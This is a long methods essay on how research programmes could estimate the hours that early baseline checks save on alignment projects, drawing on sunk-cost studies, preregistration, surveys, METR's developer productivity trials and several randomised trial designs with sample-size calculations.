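Project logs would be less important if researchers promptly abandoned doomed projects even without a baseline check. Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that they may be slow to do so, though waiting to quit is sometimes sensible.

*Time to exit* (Elfenbein and Knott, 2015) studied when US banks left the market between 1984 and 1997. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in *More on ACAC* (2011), a substantial proportion of exits came later than a rational benchmark would predict, even after allowing for the value of keeping options open. Most of the delay seemed to come from banks trying to avoid leaving by mistake. There were also signs of escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. The published version likewise found that the pattern fitted rational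 delay by banks unsure of their own ability.

A research team that keeps going after a bad month may be spending some of its remaining hours on getting better evidence about whether the method can work, which reduces the chance of abandoning a method that would have worked. An early baseline check that lets the team stop sooner is an improvement only if its result is good enough to replace that evidence. In the SAE probing project, the first two weeks of comparisons were not good enough to do so.

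Personal stakes may lengthen the delay. *Equity stakes and exit* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants with strong financial incentives stayed too optimistic and left late, while those without them left at nearly the best time. A researcher who has built a career on one method has more at stake than a fellow with a ten-week project, so logs from mentorship programmes might understate R for established laboratories. But scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort named their publication record as an obstacle more often than anything else, which would give them a reason to continue a weak project until it yielded a paper.

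The most direct evidence on scientists comes from interviews. *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project* (Perignat and Fleming, 2022) reports interviews with 11 scientists from the pharmaceutical industry and 8 from universities about sunk costs, the time and money that a project has already used and cannot get back. One industry scientist described a project that took a year to end because an influential physician was emotionally invested in it. Some companies try to prevent this by rewarding people who show that a project should stop and by setting decision points in advance.

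Most of the academics reviewed their projects every one to six months, which gives a rough idea of R when nobody runs an early check. If a flaw could come to light at any time and the team acts on it only at the next review, the average wait is half the interval, or two weeks to three months. For one researcher working 100 hours a month (an invented figure), that is 50 to 300 hours. The estimate would be lower if the team sometimes stopped between reviews and higher if reviews often missed the flaw.

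Perignat and Fleming found their interviewees partly through recommendations from other scientists, and asked them about past projects whose outcomes they already knew. The interviews show that late stopping happens, but not how often. Several academics also remembered times when persistence succeeded. One described holding on to a project for far too long and getting a beautiful paper out of it. Asking people about imaginary projects is not an easy substitute, because *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* questions the scenarios that psychologists use to measure sunk-cost bias. The end dates of real projects would be better evidence.

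Even those dates may be provisional. Some of the academics said they never fully ended a project and only set it aside until another student wanted it. One had given a stopped project to a new student, who succeeded within two weeks. If the log records that project as stopped and nobody reopens the entry, an analyst will miss the later hours and may count a sound project as doomed.

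## Asking researchers before and after the check

A log of other projects can give an average for R, the hours that a stopped project would still have used. To estimate R for a particular project, we can ask the researcher working on it. We can have them write down a plan before anyone knows the baseline result, or ask them afterwards how much time the check saved. To write a plan, they only have to predict their own work, and we can compare such predictions with what happens on the projects that continue. If we ask afterwards, they already know that the method lost and have to imagine months of work that never took place.

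### What to write down before the baseline

A plan needs four entries to be useful here. The answers in the table come from an invented project that compares a new detection method with a linear probe.

| Entry | Too vague to use | Usable answer (invented) | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hours | "About a semester" | 600 in total, 200 of them before the baseline | R |
| Date of the baseline without an early check | "Before we publish" | 30 April | Usual practice |
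| Chance of beating the baseline | "We are optimistic" | 65% in the early comparison, 60% in the end | d, and how reliable the check is |
| Rule for stopping | "If results are poor" | Stop if the probe scores at least as well on validation data, with ten settings for each method | s and f |

The date of the later baseline determines how many of the 600 planned hours count towards R, in this case 200. The plan gives separate probabilities for the early and later results because a method can lose early and still win later, or the other way round. Both probabilities match the rates in the worked example. Organisers can check the early forecast against the result on every project, but the later forecast only on projects that continue.

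People tend to round such answers. The economist David McKenzie notes in the World Bank's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?* that answers cluster at 0, 50 and 100, and that most others are multiples of 5 or 10. One remedy is to ask people whether they meant an exact number and, if not, what range they had in mind.

Researchers call this kind of advance record preregistration, and some in machine learning already use it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a template by Hofman and colleagues that fixes the research question, data, metrics and baselines before anyone uses the test set. These don't include a number of hours, so a lab would have to add one. For *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), an interpretability study of a geometric property of SAE features, the researcher fixed the decision rule before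 inspecting the measurements. The result went against the prediction, and readers can check in the public record that the rule came first. A rule for stopping after a bad baseline comparison also needs to be recorded in advance, because a researcher whose method has just lost can easily find a reason to try one more setting.

### Correcting the plan for overruns

Suppose the researcher in the table runs the baseline early, finds that their method loses to it, and stops. They still had 200 hours of work planned before the later baseline. If comparable projects that continued used 1.5 times their planned hours, the estimate of R is 200 × 1.5 = 300 hours. Subtracting 15 hours for the check leaves a saving of 285 hours.

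The ratio should compare total hours used with total hours planned, counted from the project age at which the early check would have happened. It should include projects that the researchers abandoned before finishing the plan. Leaving them out would bring back the error of assuming that every plan gets finished.

The calculation assumes that the stopped project would have overrun as much as the others did, but its overrun could have been smaller or larger. A method that can't beat a linear probe may show other signs of trouble, so the researcher might have quit after 50 hours, or might have spent months trying to rescue it.

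The organisers can test the assumption by again running the baseline afterwards on projects that had no early check, then comparing the overruns of projects that beat the baseline with the overruns of projects that lost to it.

| Projects with no early check (invented) | Planned hours left | Hours used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the baseline | 500 | 870 | 1.74 |
| Lost to the baseline | 400 | 480 | 1.2 |
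| All | 900 | 1,350 | 1.5 |

Together these projects overran by 50%, but those that lost to their baselines overran by only 20%. The stopped project also lost to its baseline, so the better estimate of R is 200 × 1.2 = 240 hours. The organisers can also compare how far behind schedule each project was on the day of the check. If the stopped projects were already running later than the others, they would probably have overrun by more. With only a handful of projects, neither comparison will be conclusive.

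There seems to be no data on how well alignment researchers predict their own hours. The nearest evidence comes from software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software they had worked on for about five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and the task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it, so tasks that developers expected to take longer tended to do so.

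A correlation does not measure overruns, since it would be just as high if every task took twice as long as planned. The averages in the paper imply that tasks without AI took about 100 minutes, against a forecast of 106, while tasks with AI took about 135 minutes, against a forecast of 87. The same people forecast their familiar way of working fairly accurately but overran by about half with the newer one. This suggests that a team trying an unfamiliar method should take its overrun ratio from projects that also used one. It is unclear whether this holds for projects that last months.

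### Padded, vague and changing plans

A researcher who knows that the lab will measure savings against the plan has a reason to inflate the plan. If everyone doubles their planned hours, the correction removes the padding. The stopped project then has 400 planned hours left, but the others use only 0.75 times what they planned, so the estimate is still 400 × 0.75 = 300 hours. If people pad only the projects they expect to stop, the others still use 1.5 times what they planned, and the estimate becomes 400 × 1.5 = 600 hours.

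The simplest protection is to reward nobody for hours saved. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* similarly argues that preregistration works well as a tool but causes new problems once it becomes a badge or a goal.

A researcher could also run the baseline privately and write the plan afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) discusses a version of this, in which someone tries many setups and then registers only the one that worked. Under its proposed template, researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and which models they tried. A plan for a baseline check should likewise list every comparison the team has already run. Researchers could still lie, but lying on record is riskier than not mentioning a comparison that nobody asked about.

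Software can enforce the order of events. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that ran the experiments would not start unless the plan was identical to the version in the project's repository. Someone still has to check that such a safeguard is switched on. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* mentions a script written to enforce its plans, but nothing in the project loaded the script, and there is no evidence that it ever ran.

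For vague plans, *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* recommends clear and precise instructions, and possibly a formal review before data collection. A research manager could ask whether two readers of a stopping rule would agree on when it applies.

Good plans also change, and the record should keep the old versions. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) keeps its three amendments in dated files separate from the original. To estimate R, an analyst should use the last version from before the baseline result. If the researcher in the table finds on the second day that the data set is smaller than expected and cuts the 200 hours to 120, the estimate falls to 120 × 1.5 = 180. The analyst should ignore any cut the researcher makes after losing to the baseline, because the result may have influenced it.

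Writing plans takes time. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* found that 45% of researchers who had preregistered a study named time and effort as a problem, and 62% of those who had not preregistered worried that they would be. Four entries should take far less time than a full preregistration.

Asking researchers about their plans may change what they do. Someone who has to write down when they would run the baseline may decide to run it right away. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, found that most of their 299 respondents with experience of preregistration thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Respondents generally believed that it improved their projects, and complained mainly of stress and longer projects. If planning changes how people work, projects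 with a written plan no longer represent usual practice. A lab could check for this by comparing when it ran baselines before and after it introduced the plans.

### What researchers did after a rejected proposal

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Limiting “Garbage Can” Bias*, asked past applicants to Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) what they had done after a rejection. TESS runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Applicants send a five-page proposal along with the exact treatments and measures, and TESS has historically accepted about 14% of applications. Every project had a written proposal before the rejection, so the abandoned ones stayed in the count.

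They received 437 responses about rejected proposals. Applicants had pursued the project in 324 cases (74%) and dropped it in 113. A fuller paper by the same researchers, *Knowledge Production Processes* (2023), shows how far the 324 had got. In 34 cases the applicant had not yet collected any data, although at least two years had passed since the application. Leaving these out lowers the share to 66%. About 133 of the 437 responses reported a published or accepted paper, which would not exist if everyone had treated the rejection as final. (Co-authors answered separately, so some of these papers may count twice.)

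Research time seems to have mattered more than money. In the statistical model, an average researcher who spent 40% of their working time on research had a 71% chance of carrying on, compared with 82% for one who spent 80%. Budget size made no clear difference, probably because cheaper samples were available. Of those who carried on, 64% got their data from a crowdsourcing site and only 3% from a sample like those TESS provides.

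Both results complicate the overrun correction. If researchers with more time are more likely to continue, the projects that continue belong disproportionately to people who can spend longer on them, so comparisons should match researchers on available time. The shift to cheaper samples also shows that a project may continue in a different form from the one planned, which makes the planned hours a less reliable guide.

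The 74% is not an estimate of how many alignment projects would continue after a bad baseline result, because a rejection from TESS removes a source of data but is only weak evidence that the idea is wrong, whereas a baseline result bears directly on whether the method works. Moniz and colleagues also report no hours and note that the proposals did not always include a specific analysis plan. The study is mainly useful as a model for follow-up. A lab could follow up on its own project proposals in the same way if it added the four entries to them.

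### Asking afterwards how much time the check saved

If nobody wrote a plan, the organisers can still ask the researcher how much time the check saved. To answer, the researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the check, and there is some evidence that people are bad at this.

*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2018) tested this ability in a Nigerian business plan competition that was also an experiment, with winners receiving about $50,000 each. Three years after they applied, McKenzie asked the winners how their businesses would be doing if they had lost, and the losers how theirs would be doing if they had won, then compared each group's answers with the other group's actual results. Both groups overestimated how much winning helped a firm to grow. The losers were fairly accurate about how likely they would have been to have a firm at all if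 they had won, but this may only be because the effect was close to its maximum. The answers also did not show which subgroups of participants had benefited most.

The METR trial provides a similar test for time savings. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. After the study, they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when developers could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

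The developers reported their working time accurately. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to their own reports and 25% according to the recordings. But they misjudged how much AI had changed their time overall when they were asked in a single question at the end, even though they had done both kinds of task and noted the hours for each. A researcher whose project ended after a baseline is in a worse position to judge the effort saved, because they never saw what continuing the project would have involved.

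Developers' forecasts for individual tasks were more informative. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most. This is another reason to ask researchers in advance and about each project separately.

AI tools have improved a lot since the trial in early 2025, so the 19% slowdown shouldn't be used to judge current tools. METR (2026) tried to measure newer ones, but many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The gap of 39 percentage points also shouldn't be used as a correction factor for baseline checks. A researcher who stops in week one of a six-month plan is unlikely to be wrong about whether the check saved time, but could easily be wrong about how much.

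In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR cites the trial as a reason to be sceptical of answers to counterfactual questions. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work. They may have known about the trial and corrected their answers towards the truth, or overcorrected. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. A survey about baseline checks could instead produce overestimates, because people who recommend early checks may remember the large savings best.

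The survey also revealed other problems with self-reports. METR worded two of its questions so that the answers should have been roughly equivalent, but they differed noticeably. The most common sign of a poor response was shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

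Even a correct answer to "How long would the rest of the project have taken?" may exceed the time saved by an early baseline, because researchers might have dropped part of the plan even without one. Estimates of the time saved by AI have a similar problem. The research group Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need for each code change by 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex. On 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

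Respondents also can't report problems they never see. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster. Researchers who stopped a sound project by mistake are likewise unlikely to report the loss.

### Questions about dates and records

A survey is more useful if it asks for facts people can look up and leaves the calculation to the analyst. Such questions could replace "How much time did the baseline save you?"

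| Question | Where to look | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On what date did you first see the baseline result? | Experiment log | When the check happened |
| On what date did you last work on the complicated method? | Code history | When the project really stopped |
| How many hours did you spend on the project in each of the four weeks before the result? | Timesheet or calendar | Weekly hours |
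| When had you planned to run the baseline, and where did you write that down? | Plan or messages | Usual practice |
| In which week did you run the baseline in each of your last three projects? | Code history | Usual practice, if there was no plan |
| What was the next experiment on your list, and how long did the last similar one take? | Plan and experiment log | Part of R |
| Has anyone worked on the project since it stopped? | Code history | Whether the stop was final |

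The question about the last three projects is included because people may describe better habits than they have. A researcher who says they always run a baseline in the first month may find from the code history that, in their last three projects, they ran it in months two, four and five.

If there is no plan and the records are thin, some guesswork is unavoidable. Asking researchers for chances at fixed dates is probably better than asking for the total time saved. The question could be, "If you had not seen the baseline result, what is the chance that you would still have been working on this method one month later, three months later and six months later?" If the answers are 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance falls steadily between those dates, the expected work is 0.95 months in the first month, 1.4 in the next two and 0.9 in the last three. The total is 3.25 months, or 325 hours at 100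 hours a month, leaving out any work after month six.

These answers are still guesses about something that didn't happen, and nobody seems to have tested how accurate such guesses are. But they allow for the chance of quitting, which a researcher asked for a single total may forget. The organisers could also put the same question in the plans of projects that have no early check and see how many of those projects are still running on each date.

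The choice of respondents matters as well as the wording of the questions. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may be less biased about the gains than the workers. In a mentorship programme, this could mean asking both the fellow and the research manager.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Moniz and colleagues had a far higher response rate with a known list of applicants, several reminders and payments of $10 to $25. They received 544 responses, which is 61% or 69% of those eligible, depending on which of their two papers gives the correct number of eligible people. A lab with a list of its projects could use the same approach.

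## Comparing projects by randomising when the baseline result is seen

Plans and surveys depend on people's guesses, and logs depend on finding projects that are similar enough to compare. Comparisons between teams that already check early and teams that don't are hard to interpret, because the two kinds of team differ in other ways. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* call for applications, fellows with Anthropic's mentors get about a week to try out projects before they state their preferences. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center do mathematical work, and most take on several projects. If the Anthropic projects used fewer hours, the reason might be the trial week, the mentors, the topics or the fellows' skill.

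Random assignment removes such differences on average, because chance decides which projects get the early check. Nobody seems to have run such a trial of early baseline checks, but four designs look possible.

| Design | What chance decides | What the trial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered introduction | When each research group starts to require early checks | The effect of the whole policy, including on which projects people start |
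| Encouragement | Which teams the organisers urge to check early | The effect of urging and, with further assumptions, of the check itself |
| Delayed disclosure | Which teams see their baseline result at once | The hours saved by seeing the result sooner |
| Continuation | Which stopped projects carry on | Remaining hours and false stops |

### Introducing the check in some groups first

If a programme introduced early checks in one cohort and compared it with earlier ones, the difference would also reflect other changes between cohorts, particularly in the AI tools that fellows use to write code. If better tools shortened projects by 5% from each cohort to the next, the first three cohorts with the check would use about 14% fewer hours than the three before them, even if the check had no effect.

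A stepped wedge trial reduces this problem by having groups switch at different, randomly chosen times. A third of the mentors' research groups might adopt the check in the second cohort, another third in the next and the rest in the one after. In the second and third cohorts, the organisers can then compare groups that have switched with groups that haven't, while everybody has the same tools. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* notes that more groups have the new policy towards the end, so the analysis still has to allow for trends over time.

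It also warns of selection bias when people can find out which groups have the policy. MATS applicants choose which mentors to apply to, so those who dislike early checks could avoid the groups that require them. Keeping the schedule secret until after admissions would prevent this.

This design can capture any change in the projects mentors propose when they know that every project will face a baseline in week one, which the other designs mostly miss. Its main weakness is that a programme has few groups. Fellows under one mentor share topics and habits, so we learn less from ten projects in one group than from ten in separate groups. Lijo simulated a similar situation, with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each and an effect that varied between workers. Confidence intervals calculated as if the tasks were independent contained the true value 88% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

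### Urging some teams to check early

The organisers could instead contact a random half of the teams in week one, offer them help with running a baseline and urge them to do it. Few people would object, because nobody has to comply and nobody loses anything.

The closest precedent is a business study, *Learning to Quit?* (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2024), which randomly offered training to some of 553 technology startups at 12 co-working sites in the United States. The training consisted of six four-hour sessions on topics including how to assess the likely demand for a product. After three years, 26% of the startups offered training were still operating, compared with 34% of the others. The startups offered training closed about 105 days sooner on average.

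The training might have helped founders recognise hopeless businesses, or it might simply have discouraged them. To find out, Bailey and colleagues compared the success of all startups in each group, including those that had closed. If the training had discouraged good and bad founders equally, the share that raised money should have fallen. Instead, startups offered training were 8.5 to 10 percentage points more likely to raise venture capital, and their peak employment was 21–28% higher. In a 2026 version of the paper, Bailey and colleagues also report higher revenue among the survivors.

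A baseline trial should likewise count the valuable results from every project in each group. Comparing only the projects that survive would make almost any rule that ends weak projects look good. But even the full comparison can hide false stops. For example, the startup course may have taught founders to raise money, which could have made up for some good businesses closing by mistake.

Encouragement works badly when few teams respond to it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an experiment at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in which researchers randomly chose 22,467 reviews of submitted papers to receive AI feedback. Reviewers then updated 5,031 of them, or 22%. If only 22% of encouraged teams run an early check because of the encouragement, the average difference between the encouraged and unencouraged groups is only 22% of the effect on those teams. The trial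 then needs about 20 times as many projects to detect that difference as it would if every encouraged team responded.

Dividing the difference in hours by the difference in uptake estimates the average saving for teams that checked early because they were encouraged to. If the encouraged group averages 20 fewer hours per project and its share of teams checking early is 22 percentage points higher (both figures are invented), those teams saved an average of about 90 hours each. This estimate is correct only if the encouragement affects hours just by getting teams to check the baseline early. That might not hold, because a message about stopping early could also make a team reconsider its project for other reasons.

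### Running every baseline and delaying some of the results

Medical researchers sometimes test every patient but reveal the results for only some of them, chosen at random. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, call this random disclosure. One of their examples is a trial of ultrasound scans in 150 pregnant women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly. Doctors saw the scans of one group, and the researchers urged them not to admit women to hospital for slow growth if the scan was normal. Doctors did not see the other group's scans and gave those women the usual care. In *1-Year Outcomes of Angina Management Guided by Invasive Coronary Function Testing (CorMicA)*, every patient had an invasive heart test, but the cardiologists learned the results for only half of them.

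A version for baselines could work as follows:

1. By the end of week one, each team gives an outsider its data, a first version of its method and its written stopping rule.
2. The outsider runs the same set of baselines for every project, without knowing which group it will join.
3. A computer randomly decides whether the team sees the result at once or at the end of week four.
4. Every team logs its hours until the project ends, and also logs any baselines it runs for itself.

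Teams in the delayed group must be free to run their own baselines, because some would normally do so. Forbidding this would exaggerate the estimated saving.

Having every result makes the trial more efficient because the organisers can concentrate on projects that lose to their baseline. Those that beat it will probably continue in either group. In the worked example, 35% of projects lose. Averaging over all projects shrinks the effect to 35% of its size among the losing ones, which multiplies the number of projects needed by about eight. Using only the losing projects means testing about three projects for each one used, so the whole trial is about a third of the size. Hot and colleagues derive the same relationship for patients on whom two tests disagree.

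Suppose that losing projects use an average of 100 hours if the team members see the result immediately and 180 if they see it in week four. Seeing it earlier saves 80 hours per losing project, or 28 hours averaged over all projects. This difference excludes the outsider's work, which is the same in both groups. If each check takes 15 hours, the net saving is 13 hours per project, before subtracting anything for false stops.

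These figures compare seeing the baseline result in week one with seeing it by week four. If teams would normally run their baselines in month three, the delayed group sees its results earlier than usual, so the trial understates the saving.

The delay may also change how teams react to a result. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, randomly assigned 148 three-person teams to five schedules of access to an AI assistant during a 40-minute design task. Some teams had it for 15 minutes while searching for ideas, and others for 15 minutes while selecting and developing them. Experts rated the early group's work 0.62 standard deviations higher than the late group's. In the selection stage, teams that first received the assistant late used 29% of their queries for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had it throughout. A team that learns of a bad baseline result in week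 four may likewise look for new ways to rescue its method, when it would have stopped if it had learned of the result in week one.

If the groups use the same number of hours, the reason may be unclear. The early group may have ignored its results, or the delayed group may have run its own baselines in week two. Logs of how the early group used its results and whether the delayed group ran baselines would help to distinguish these explanations.

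Evidence from startup founders gives some reason to expect a weak response. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell used data from 87 competitions for new ventures, 34 of which privately told founders how they ranked, and compared low-ranked with higher-ranked losers with and without that disclosure. Bad news made founders about 13% more likely to abandon their ventures, with less effect on mature ventures. The competitions did not choose at random whether to disclose ranks, and a rank from judges is vaguer than losing to a linear probe, but many people clearly carry on after discouraging feedback.

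### The objection to withholding a bad result

The obvious objection to delayed disclosure is that the organisers let people keep working on a project that the organisers know is failing. Losing three weeks is serious for a fellow who has ten weeks to produce something.

The organisers can't be certain that the project is failing, since 9% of the projects with a bad early result in the worked example are sound. Under usual practice, the fellow wouldn't have had a result in week one either. But once the result exists, withholding it is a choice, and these two points are not enough to justify it on their own.

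A short delay limits the harm, but also the size of the saving the trial can measure. At 40 hours a week, a trial with a three-week delay can measure a saving of at most 120 hours on a project, even if the project would otherwise have continued for 300. The programme could also offer everyone in the delayed group three more weeks of funding, whatever their result. If the outsider finds a bug or faulty data, both groups should hear about it immediately, because the trial is not meant to test withholding that kind of information.

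Fellows would have to agree to the delay, and the organisers would need to explain it clearly. *Acceptability of at-home urine self-testing for bladder health problems* reports interviews with participants in a medical study that withheld some of their test results. Participants generally accepted random assignment, but only about half of one group remembered it and said they understood it. Many were surprised that the researchers had measured more than one thing, and opinions on withholding results varied widely. A mentorship programme could ask fellows to confirm in week one that they understand a result may be withheld until later.

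Asking for consent may change what people do, because a fellow who knows that somebody has run a baseline may run one too. To check for this, the organisers can compare how early the delayed group ran its own baselines with how early previous cohorts ran theirs. If the delayed group ran them much earlier, it no longer represents usual practice.

### Continuing a random sample of stopped projects

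Delayed disclosure cannot show what would have happened after week four. To learn that, the organisers could randomly select some of the projects that a bad baseline result would normally end and have them continue.

In the simplest version, teams that decide to stop after seeing the baseline result enter a lottery, and the winners receive funding to finish their plans. Reviewers later judge whether each funded project produced anything valuable. This gives a direct estimate of how many stops are mistakes, although a team that knows its method has lost to the baseline may put in less effort and miss a good result. It gives a poor estimate of the hours a team would have spent if it had continued without the lottery, because a funded team will probably finish its plan when it might otherwise have given up halfway.

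A stricter version avoids both problems by keeping the result from the team. The outsider applies the team's own written stopping rule. If the rule calls for a stop, the outsider randomly either tells the team the result, and the team stops, or says nothing, and the team continues as usual. The projects that continue show how long such work lasts and how often the rule would have ended something valuable. But the team could spend months on a method that has already lost to the baseline, which is much harder to justify than a three-week delay. Only people who agreed in advance should take part, and probably only a few of them.

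In both versions, teams need to agree before the lottery. If they could refuse after winning, the teams that still believed in their projects would be the most likely to accept, and the sample might contain too many false stops.

A fairly small sample could support or undermine a stopping rule. With the values in the worked example, a team should stop only if the project's chance of being doomed is above 77%, so false stops have to make up less than 23% of all stops. Lijo has a formula for how many AI drafts someone must check, finding no errors, before it is safe to stop checking. Applied here, it shows that if 12 projects continue and all of them fail, the organisers can be 95% confident that false stops are below 23%. The same confidence that they are below 5% would take 59 failures and no successes.

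The true share in the worked example is about 9%, so the chance that all 12 projects would fail is only one in three. If one succeeded, the organisers would need 18 failures as well to reach the same conclusion.

Continuing projects is expensive. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned research idea from either a person or a language model. The researchers worked 103 hours on average and received $20 an hour, a $600 bonus and their computing costs. At those rates, 12 projects that each lasted another 300 hours would cost about $79,000, excluding computing, unless AI agents did some of the work.

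Si and colleagues also had experts review the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. A continuation trial could mix its projects with others that had beaten a baseline, so reviewers would not know which had lost to their baselines.

### How many projects a trial needs

A few projects run much longer than the rest, so it helps to analyse the logarithm of hours. The standard formula for the number of projects in each of two groups is:

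n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation of log hours, and δ is the difference in log hours that the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the trial would detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time.

The table assumes σ = 1, which means about two-thirds of projects take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one. Nobody seems to have measured σ for alignment projects. The value of δ is ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, for a 20% cut and ln 2, or 0.693, for a halving.

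| Cut in hours | Projects per group | Projects in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,414 | 2,828 |
| 20% | about 315 | 630 |
| 30% | about 123 | 246 |
| 50% | about 33 | 66 |

MATS had 98 fellows in its summer 2025 cohort and 120 in summer 2026, which it described as its largest cohort to date. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, advertised more than 130 three-month projects for spring 2026. Detecting a 20% cut in research effort would take more than five cohorts of 120, even if every fellow took part and had a separate project. One cohort would be enough to detect a 50% cut.

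For delayed disclosure, these numbers refer to projects that lose to their baselines. In the invented example, average hours fall from 180 to 100, a cut of 44%. If typical hours fall in the same proportion, the trial needs about 45 losing projects per group. With 35% of projects losing, the outsider would have to test about 260 projects, a little more than two of MATS's largest cohorts. That is a lot of work, but it seems possible within a year or so.

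With fewer projects, chance differences can look like real savings. In the trial by Si and colleagues, people working on human ideas spent an average of 112.6 hours, and those working on AI ideas spent 93.7, or 17% less. Si and colleagues consider a gap of this size normal for such small groups.

Their study also shows how to reduce the noise. When they compared the finished projects directly, with one average score per project, the difference between human and AI ideas was inconclusive. The result was much clearer when they compared each project's score with the score reviewers had given the idea beforehand. A baseline trial could use planned hours in the same way. If the logs of planned and actual hours have a correlation of 0.6, similar to that for developers' forecasts in METR's 2025 trial, adjusting for planned hours removes 36% of the variance and reduces the number of projects needed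 per group from 315 to about 202.

### What went wrong in METR's follow-up trial

These calculations assume that people enter all their projects and finish the trial. METR (2026) reported in February that this did not happen in its second trial of AI coding tools. The trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. As in the 2025 trial, METR randomised whether developers could use AI for each task. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools.

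The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. Others didn't join or dropped out, and METR thinks the pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

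METR believes that the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most, so its estimates are probably too low. TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some support. It estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take substantially less time with AI. TFD could make this comparison because METR had recorded developers' forecasts before assigning the tasks.

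A baseline trial could fail in similar ways. A fellow who always runs a baseline in week one may decline to join rather than risk having to wait until week four. The trial would then contain too many people who normally check late, and its estimate of what the rule saves across the programme would be too high. Fellows might also keep out projects they expect to lose to the baseline, which would leave too few losing projects to analyse.

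METR's experience suggests several safeguards:

- List every project before asking for consent, with its planned hours and the chance of beating the baseline, so that the organisers can see which kinds are missing.
- Ask fellows to enter all their projects for the cohort instead of choosing which to submit.
- Assign projects only after the outsider has run the baselines, so that fewer people have time to drop out in between.
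- Keep each project in its assigned group in the analysis, even if the team finds out the result early or leaves.
- Record whether the project stopped or the person left. Of the 66 people who joined the trial by Si and colleagues, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons.
- Log hours for each project as people work. Some of METR's developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.
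- Pay enough to keep people in the trial. Bailey and colleagues gave each startup $1,000 at the start and could demand it back if the startup did not complete its surveys. After two years, about 80% of the surviving startups were still responding.

METR is also considering assigning AI use to whole developers instead of individual tasks. This would make it harder for developers to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. A baseline trial would have the same drawbacks if most fellows have only one main project.

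Some hours will still be missing, often more in one group than in the other. A method called Lee bounds shows how much this could affect the comparison. Suppose each group has 50 losing projects, and the organisers know the hours for 45 in the early group but only 36 in the delayed group. They remove the nine longest projects from the 45 and calculate the difference between the groups. Then they put those nine back, remove the nine shortest and recalculate. If a delay never makes a team more likely to report, the true difference for projects that would report their hours in either group lies between the two results, apart from sampling error.

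*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses this method for an experiment in which 85% of participants completed two of the briefings and 92% completed the other three. The bounds showed that the difference in dropout alone could not have reversed either main result.

### Averages and the share of projects helped

Even a perfect trial can't show how many projects an early check helped, because each project is done either with the check or without it, not both. Suppose two projects take 100 and 300 hours with an early check, and two comparable projects take 200 and 400 hours without one. The average saving is 100 hours. The check may have saved 100 hours on each project. Alternatively, without the check, the 100-hour project might have taken 400 hours and the 300-hour project 200. The check would then have saved 300 hours on one and added 100 to the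 other. The data fit both possibilities, so the check may have helped all of the projects or only half.

Lijo applied this reasoning to METR's 2025 trial. Even ignoring sampling error, the data are consistent with AI saving time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

Delaying disclosure would narrow the range, because the organisers know the baseline result for every project. Seeing a good result early is unlikely to shorten a project, so in the worked example the check could help at most about 35% of projects.

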